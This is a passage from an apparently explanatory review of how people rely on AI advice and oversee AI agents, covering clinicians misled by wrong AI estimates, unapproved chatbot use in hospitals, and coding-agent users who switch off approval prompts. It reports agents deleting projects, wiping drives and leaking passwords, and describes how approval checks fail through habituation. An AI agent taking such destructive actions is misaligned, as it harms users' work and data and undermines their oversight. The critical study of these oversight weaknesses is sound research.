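Wrong AI estimates barely affected the advanced residents. Among the early-stage residents, these errors harmed judgements about cancers most. When the AI underestimated a cancer's risk, these residents recommended the right next step in 12 of 25 judgements, compared with 23 of 25 when its estimate was right.

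Surprisingly, the fourth-year residents seemed harder to mislead than very experienced radiologists, most likely because the residents read written descriptions and saw no images. If a report describes an irregular mass with spiky edges and the AI puts the risk of cancer at 10%, anyone who has learned what those words mean can see the contradiction. A radiologist reading a mammogram must first decide what the image shows, and the AI's suggested grade can influence that decision.

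*Augmentation or erosion* offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more in some trials than in others. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. The review presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It would also explain the pathologists' results in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, since most had over 15 years' experience but no quick way to confirm a percentage of tumour cells. At the clinic, a nurse's knowledge of drug interactions won't help her if she doesn't open the record, although it might help her decide which drafts to check against it.

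The advanced residents may also have made their decisions without using the AI's estimates, since someone who ignores advice does equally well whether it is right or wrong. They did read the estimates, because their median confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 was 5 in the right ones and 1 in the wrong ones. Early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but they often followed them anyway. Because each group had only ten residents, and more years of training coincided with having done the breast rotation, the experiment can't show which kind of experience made the difference.

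Ignoring a tool's advice is safe only when the advice would add little. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. If they are right, experts' confidence in their own judgement can lead them to reject good advice along with bad.

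### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

If medical knowledge is not enough, an employer might teach staff how AI tools go wrong. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial aimed to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT when they make diagnoses. Each physician worked through six written cases. One group could consult error-free advice from the model, while the other could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the cases.

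The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. The preprint reporting the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, presents this voluntary use as the open question. A physician who had learned to distrust the tool could have chosen not to use it. Even so, *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the group exposed to errors reasoned less accurately than the other group.

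The trial shows that the course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Suppose physicians score 85% with right advice whether or not they have taken the course, but with wrong advice they score 60% without the course and 75% with it. The course would then have cut the loss from 25 points to 10. But a trial of trained physicians alone would find only the 10-point gap, and it would find the same gap if the course were useless and untrained physicians also lost 10 points. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then give some of each group wrong advice.

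Skitka's experiment included an untrained group, and her lesson reduced only commission errors. But the effect of a short lesson on students may not predict the effect of 20 hours of teaching on physicians well.

Training can also encourage people to use a tool more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reports a randomised simulation, cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians have had AI-literacy training. If trained physicians benefit more because they consult the model more readily and take its suggestions more seriously, their performance might also suffer more when it is wrong. Studies of training therefore need to measure its effects both when the model's advice is right and when it is wrong.

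Part of the problem may have little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A lesson on how language models produce false statements would not address a general habit of deferring to a second opinion. It might be more useful to teach the clinic's nurses that this tool tends to leave out follow-up questions, because they would know what to look for in a draft that reads well.

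### Paying people to reject wrong answers

The cost-benefit view predicts that people will check more when they have more to gain from being right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this in the last of three experiments on *cognitive surrender*, its term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could open a ChatGPT chat beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

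In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants with AI opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

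The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles for which people opened the chat. Participants followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong. Many of them would have given the same wrong answer without help, because it was the most tempting one, so the comparison with the group that had no AI is a better measure of harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If the chat affected only people who opened it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points, a large loss but far less than 80%.

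Following the AI does not prove that a participant failed to think, because someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied it. Participants also had little reason to prefer their own judgement, as they solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone and the AI was right about half the time. With AI they solved about 51%, slightly more than without it. Their confidence is harder to defend, since it averaged 77% with AI and 65% without, and did not fall reliably among people who received more wrong answers.

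In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but were no more likely to follow wrong advice once they had opened the chat (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). Across all three experiments, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less affected by whether the AI was right, and people who trusted AI more were more affected.

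In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback. Those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of everything. But they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

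Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so either could have produced the improvement. Feedback seems at least as likely as pay. About half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people who learned immediately that they had followed a wrong answer would soon realize the tool was unreliable. Nurses rarely get feedback that quickly.

Pay and feedback mostly made participants better at solving the puzzles themselves. Each participant answered one puzzle without AI, and 64.2% of those with pay and feedback got it right, compared with 42.4% of the others. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with pay and feedback, which had more correct answers to lose, and by about 12 points in the other group. The difference between these drops may be chance, since the baseline is a single puzzle per person,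 but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

Financial incentives alone have had mixed results. They reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference to Beck and colleagues' annotators. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) examined how often people admit they can't tell. Participants did so somewhat more often when money was at stake, but AI advice sharply reduced these answers whether or not it was.

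Admitting uncertainty is useful in work where it leads people to ask for help. For example, a nurse who is unsure how to answer a question about a new medicine would normally pass it to a doctor. If a fluent AI draft makes her feel that the question has an answer, she may send the draft instead. A bonus for accuracy might not restore the habit of asking.

### What planted errors can and cannot tell

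The experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) was closer to professionals' ordinary work than puzzles and invented cases are, because its 20 primary care physicians reviewed the sort of message they deal with every week. Despite their relevant expertise, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

The share of errors that physicians missed may have been higher than the share of faulty drafts they left unedited, because a physician can rewrite the greeting and leave the mistake. If physicians had left 40% of the faulty drafts unedited, corrected the error in all the others, and caught each error independently, about 13% of them, or two or three of the 20, would have caught all four. Only one did, which could be chance in such a small group but would also be expected if some edited drafts still contained the error.

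In that experiment, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. The share of wrong advice was 30% in the mammography experiment and about half in the experiments with residents and puzzles. These high rates make the effect on overall accuracy look larger than it would be with a better tool. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the mammography results imply an overall accuracy of about 71% for the very experienced radiologists and 62% for the inexperienced ones. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded to them in the same way, the figures would be about 82% and 79%. Most of the advantage of experience in average accuracy would disappear, but experience would still matter to the women whose mammograms received wrong suggestions.

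However, the radiologists might respond differently if errors were rarer. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case has a chance to become suspicious. After 1,000 good suggestions, she would probably trust the tool more, and the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that she would also look less hard for something rare. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate the total harm but understate how likely people are to miss each error. On the other hand, people might be more careful in real work because their mistakes could injure a patient, which was impossible in these experiments.

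The results also depend on which errors the researchers choose. Shaw and Nave used the wrong answers that people find most tempting. The residents saw risk estimates that were wrong by at least 33 points, and an error of 15 points might have misled the advanced residents too. An experiment with a simulated tool measures how people respond to the chosen errors, and a real tool will make different ones.

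Tools in real use can perform as badly as simulated ones. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in a later independent evaluation of about 38,000 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinical expertise offered little protection. A doctor can judge whether her own patient has sepsis, but she sees alerts one at a time and can't tell from them how often the model fails across a hospital.

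### Specialists who saw the patient next

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in ordinary care and did not find it. Their randomised trial included 2,069 patients waiting to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes answering questions from a chatbot, which wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for an average of 15 seconds before the consultation. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex beforehand.

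Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the specialist had seen a chatbot's report, using 576 notes from consultations with a report and 300 from consultations without one. The two sets should have differed if specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, but the program did no better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences when they looked separately at five parts of the notes, including diagnoses, tests and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

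The result is evidence against wholesale copying, though the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. It is much weaker evidence about whether specialists accepted rare errors. Suppose the chatbot suggested a wrong diagnosis for 3% of patients and specialists accepted half of these. About nine of the 576 notes would then contain a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot, and only about three of those would be among the third of the notes that the researchers kept for testing the program. No such program could reliably find three unusual notes, particularly when the wrong diagnoses were plausible. Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not count how many the specialists caught.

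The specialists' notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnoses in 66.7% of cases. Clear disagreement was rare, because in most of the other cases the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. High agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, or that specialists followed it. To find out, researchers could have the chatbot interview every patient but hide half of the reports from the specialists. If the specialists' diagnoses matched the chatbot's more often when they had seen its reports, the reports must have influenced them. Independent experts could then judge whether the diagnoses had improved.

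Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot alone lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 without it, so the specialists did rely on it for something. Of the 72 specialists who found it useful for their decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses and 56 valued not having to take the whole history themselves. If they skipped questions that the chatbot had already asked, a mistake in its account of the patient's allergies could go uncorrected.

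But the specialists also had a safeguard that most of the experiments lacked. After reading the report, each specialist talked to the patient, who could contradict it. The ordinary consultation therefore gave her evidence independent of the tool, without her having to remember to check. The clinic's nurses, by contrast, have no routine step that makes them consult the record.

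## Whether bypassing controls makes AI-assisted work less safe

The specialists in the Chinese trial used a chatbot that their hospitals were testing. Other professionals use AI tools that their workplace hasn't approved, or switch off the prompts that would let them stop an AI agent. The repair view predicts that people will do this where a control gets in the way of their work, and suggests that they often lose little safety by doing so. A fair amount of evidence supports the prediction. There is much less evidence on how much safety people lose, and some of it comes from companies with a product to sell.

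### Physicians who consulted ChatGPT on their own

In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) found by accident that physicians were using shadow AI, meaning tools that no employer had approved. In December 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work, asking open questions such as how AI had changed the way they did their tasks. In their written answers, physicians described using unapproved tools, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices.

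A Swedish physician who asked ChatGPT about a patient's diagnosis bypassed two controls. EU law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass an assessment before clinical use, and ChatGPT had not passed one. Her hospital had not vetted or bought it either. The law is less clear about using ChatGPT for administrative work or to read up on research.

Some physicians asked ChatGPT to suggest diagnoses for rare conditions or puzzling symptoms, as they might ask a colleague. One typed in a patient's history, examination findings and test results after removing the identifying details. Another used it to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Others wanted to keep up with research or were curious, and several had programmed their own tools.

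Petersson and colleagues conclude that physicians used these tools mainly to make up for the lack of approved ones. This conclusion fits the use of the tools for second opinions and letters better than their use out of curiosity. The physicians who wanted better administrative tools also didn't say whether they cared about formal approval, so some might have kept using ChatGPT even if the hospital had offered an alternative.

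The risks include plausible but wrong medical information and patient data passing through outside systems. One physician worried that younger colleagues would rely on AI and never develop clinical experience. But Petersson and colleagues did not measure errors, leaks or harm to patients. They infer that physicians benefit immediately, while much of the legal and security risk falls on the hospital and builds up slowly. If so, a physician will learn little from her own experience about the risk she is creating.

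Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic drafts a reply with a chatbot on her phone and copies it into the portal. She might not see that this leaves the clinic with no record that a model wrote it. If someone later discovers that the model has been giving wrong doses, the clinic can trace drafts from its own tool, but not hers.

Approval doesn't guarantee a better tool, however, as the hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model found. A physician who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion on a case has probably already formed her own, so she may think harder about the case than a colleague who receives a finished draft from an approved system, though nobody has compared the two.

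### A survey from a company that sells an alternative

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 518 health care workers, about half of them providers and half administrators. Of the respondents, 17% had used unapproved AI tools at work and 40% had encountered them. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* adds the two figures, which is correct only if the two groups don't overlap. One in ten respondents said they had used such a tool for direct patient care.

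Wolters Kluwer, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools for health care. Its page on the results promotes one of its products and quotes its chief executive saying that clinicians should use only purpose-built systems. The company has a reason to make shadow AI look common and dangerous. But people are often reluctant to admit to breaking rules, so the 17% figure could be too low.

Among those who had used unapproved tools, 45% said their main reason was speed and 24% said the tools worked better than the approved ones. These answers fit the repair view, though a tool can be faster because it avoids a broken system or because it skips a useful step. Only about 88 people had used unapproved tools, so 45% is at most 40 people. Wolters Kluwer also contrasts the 26% of providers who were experimenting or curious with 10% of administrators, but these are roughly ten providers and five administrators.

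Physicians in Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* describe the gap in similar terms. One says that the hospital has been "evaluating AI tools" for two years and nothing happens. Another uses ChatGPT and OpenEvidence on their own while waiting for the employer to catch up.

This explains why staff use unapproved tools, but it can't show whether patients are worse off. Incident reports are unlikely to help much, because someone who used a chatbot against the rules has a reason not to mention it.

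### From approving each step to approving everything

Coding agents leave better records. A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that carries out the model's instructions on the user's computer. The user describes a task, and the model responds with an instruction, such as to read a file or run a command. The harness checks the instruction against its rules and carries it out, refuses it or asks the user for approval. It then passes the result back to the model, which issues the next instruction. A session can include hundreds of these steps.

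Users can usually approve an action once, or tell the harness not to ask again about similar ones. They can also choose full auto-approval, which some products and users call "YOLO mode". A user may approach full auto-approval gradually, by turning off prompts for one harmless command after another until few remain.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from its coding agent, Claude Code, to show that more experienced users rely more on auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

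The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The figures therefore don't show that ordinary users would double their use of auto-approval with practice.

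*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how users decide whether to approve an agent's permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that answering prompts defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

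Respondents believed their carelessness was selective. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Many were more permissive when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do less damage. This roughly follows the checking rule, since people save their attention for actions that could do them more harm.

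But these are self-reports, and the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often overestimated how strong their checks were. Many of the practitioners also doubted that an agent's actions always matched its description of them. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

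A programmer can review an agent's code thoroughly and still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. The agent might read a file of passwords or delete a folder without leaving any sign in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 105 of 203 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

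The "at least one type" figure makes this sound worse than it is, because the survey asked about seven types. The share who often approved a given type without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet and connected services. Letting an agent look up documentation online is often harmless. Often letting it read secrets without close review is harder to defend, particularly since 68% of the whole sample were very or extremely concerned about leaking them.

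Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that people who approve actions without close review see more go wrong. Even so, knowing about the problems had apparently not stopped them from approving actions this way.

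Another of the survey's results is harder to reconcile with the repair view. If developers dropped the prompts because they had found a better way to stay safe, we would expect those who gave agents more freedom to use more safeguards, such as restricted access. Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of activity and safeguard and found no reliable link in any of them. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The interviewees who relied on isolated environments may therefore be more careful than most developers.

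In one encouraging exception, developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line lists of changes, less often approved four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This may simply be because they are more careful people.

### Have experienced users lost control?

In Anthropic's records, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, which seems to contradict the rise in auto-approval. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt.

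On this reading, auto-approval resembles the way a senior doctor supervises a trainee, staying within reach without approving every step. Other evidence partly supports this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people who seemed to know more about their task let Claude do more per instruction, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Their sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often. However, a model rated both expertise and success from transcripts, the study could not track what happened to the work afterwards, and a session can succeed at its task while leaking a password.

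The two averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the people who interrupt. Suppose experienced users ran 40 of every 100 turns with full auto-approval and interrupted nine of the 100. All nine interruptions could have come in the 60 turns with prompts, leaving the other 40 unwatched. This extreme case is unlikely, but Anthropic would need to publish the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone to rule it out.

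Some of the rise in interruptions could also come from users objecting in a different way. Once users switch prompts off, they can no longer object by refusing an action, only by interrupting. If a beginner refused three actions and interrupted five times in 100 turns, and later switched the prompts off and interrupted eight times in another 100, she would be objecting as often as before.

In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason people gave the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by complaints that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch mostly for work going in the wrong direction rather than for danger, though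 they may notice danger while doing so.

Watching also works only when a mistake unfolds slowly enough for the user to step in. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after two files out of 20. But if the agent deletes a folder, the files may be gone before she has read the line on the screen. Watching instead of approving is therefore reasonable only for mistakes that she can undo.

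Most actions seem to be of the first kind. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it also found that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving a long series of steps one by one is impractical, as Anthropic points out, but a long series also has more places for something to go wrong.

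### What the approval prompts were worth

Bypassing approval prompts reduces users' control only if the prompts gave them control in the first place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether they did. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

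The decline looks like habituation, but it may also arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who are. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

In real use, people approve 97% of the prompts, but that figure alone proves little because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of that difference may be because a plan can be wrong in more ways than a request to list some files. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer in it was always to refuse.

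A developer who approves every prompt without reading it looks careful in the log, as does the nurse who ticks the box on drafts she hasn't checked. A colleague who turned the prompts off would look far more reckless, although the agent may be almost as free to do damage on the first developer's computer.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check called auto mode. It therefore had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on most of the company's paid plans for individuals and small teams.

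It also compared harm in real sessions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. How strongly this favors auto mode depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. If the systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions. The comparison also leaves out the users who matter most here, those who switch off the prompts without replacing them. A quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

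### Reports of deleted and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described attacks that someone had shown to be possible, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. Agents had overwritten source code, wiped whole drives and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to fix.

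Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290. One developer turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, which was a sensible goal, but the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 auto-approval reports are about 28% of the total, but whether that is a lot depends on how common auto-approval was. If users ran 20% of their sessions with auto-approval, those sessions would have produced reports at about 1.5 times the rate of the others. If they ran 40% that way, the rate would have been only about 0.6 times as high. The 20% and 40% figures come from Anthropic's study of one product, while Zhong and colleagues covered 13, so the true share could lie outside that range. The reports are therefore consistent with auto-approval being either more or less dangerous than prompts.

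User reports have other limits as a measure of risk. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about an afternoon spent restoring files, and they are unlikely to report that an approval prompt prevented damage. Some users may also not have mentioned their settings.

If all 80 users had seen a prompt and refused as often as the testers did, they would have stopped about 11 of the 80 problems. Real users might have done better with their own files, but Zhong and colleagues also found 31 reports in which the prompt was uninformative. The prompt shows a command but not its effects, so approving a routine request to run a setup script can authorise anything the script contains. The limits of the harness contributed to 218 of the reports and problems with user review to 105, though the categories overlap. These findings support the repair view's claim that the control was badly designed,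 but not the further claim that people are safe without it.

### How to tell lost control from better supervision

To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to measure the harm per task under each arrangement. They would count actions that destroyed work, exposed a secret or damaged a live system against the user's wishes. If experienced users have lost control, the rate of harm should rise with experience, and many of their interruptions should come after the damage. If they have become better supervisors, the rate should stay level or fall, and they should usually interrupt in time. Researchers would also have to compare tasks of similar risk, since people may take on riskier projects as they gain experience.

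A study would also need at least three groups: one with prompts, one with an automated check, and one with neither. Without the third group, a company could show that its new check is better than prompts, but not whether the prompts were better than nothing. Removing every protection from people's real files would be unethical, but researchers could have volunteers work on copies and assign them to the groups at random.

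A study comparing serious harm in sessions with and without prompts would have to be large, because such harm is probably rare. If it occurred in one session in 10,000 with prompts and two in 10,000 without, researchers would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations outside the AI companies could collect that many. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions for its study of expertise, so it could probably attempt the comparison using existing records, and outside researchers could audit the method.

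The change of default in August allows another comparison. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan kept the old default for longer, unless their administrators chose to switch. If harm fell on the other plans in those weeks and stayed level at the Enterprise companies, the automated check would be a likely cause. The comparison would not cover people who use neither prompts nor a check.

Researchers can't rely on users to report the harm. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when, if ever, the user noticed it, the user noticed only later in 10% and never in another 8%. Users who don't watch their agents will presumably notice least, so their sessions could look safer than they are. Researchers would have to search for the damage themselves, for example by comparing files with backups and looking for exposed passwords.

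## Whether relying on a tool weakens the ability to check it

A developer who turns her approval prompts back on after a scare still has to recognise a dangerous command. If an agent has typed all her commands for a year, she may have become worse at this.

Lost skill is only one reason for a missed error. Suppose a nurse at the clinic approves a draft that tells a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen. She may have deferred to the tool, assuming it had accounted for the blood thinner. She may have lost track of the case and missed the new prescription because the tool wrote the last five replies to this patient. Or she may have the record open but no longer remember that the two drugs are dangerous together. Gan and Gan (2026) draw the same distinction in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. It matters because the remedies differ. Hiding the draft until she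 has made up her own mind would help a nurse who defers, and time to read the record would help one who has lost track. Neither would help a nurse who has forgotten the interaction, which is the problem Bainbridge warned about in discussing unused skills.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works.

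Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The tool was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the tool's introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

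Other changes that winter may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older ones. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they used only two age groups and did not know why 37% of the patients had come. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this time could affect the detection rate considerably.

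The examinations done with AI provide another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a little below the old rate of 28.4% without AI, though that difference could be chance. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the old rate to about 34%. The doctors may have become worse both with and without AI, but a change in the patients would also have lowered both rates.

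Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which would be a lapse in vigilance. They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in three months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for a marker on the screen. That habit might disappear soon after the centre removed the tool, without the retraining that a lost skill would require.

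*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline at another centre, a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, which it followed from 2021 to 2023. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that detection without AI did not deteriorate across more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved at working without the tool, and the others stayed the same. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the tool, and doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

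*Augmentation or erosion* rates the Polish result as an early signal. Its search, which ran to August 2026 and did not aim to be exhaustive, found no other direct evidence on unaided skill. To settle the question, Gan and Gan propose giving a tool to teams in random order and periodically testing every team without it. If half of the Polish centres had received the AI six months later, the end of screening would have affected both halves, and a larger fall among the early adopters would have suggested that the tool was responsible.

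### Programmers learning a new library

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had decades of experience before they used AI, someone who starts a job with an AI tool may never acquire the skill to check it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

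The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code. The people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be chance.

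Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
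| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers, and the groups are very small. An employer who required everyone to ask follow-up questions might not get similar scores.

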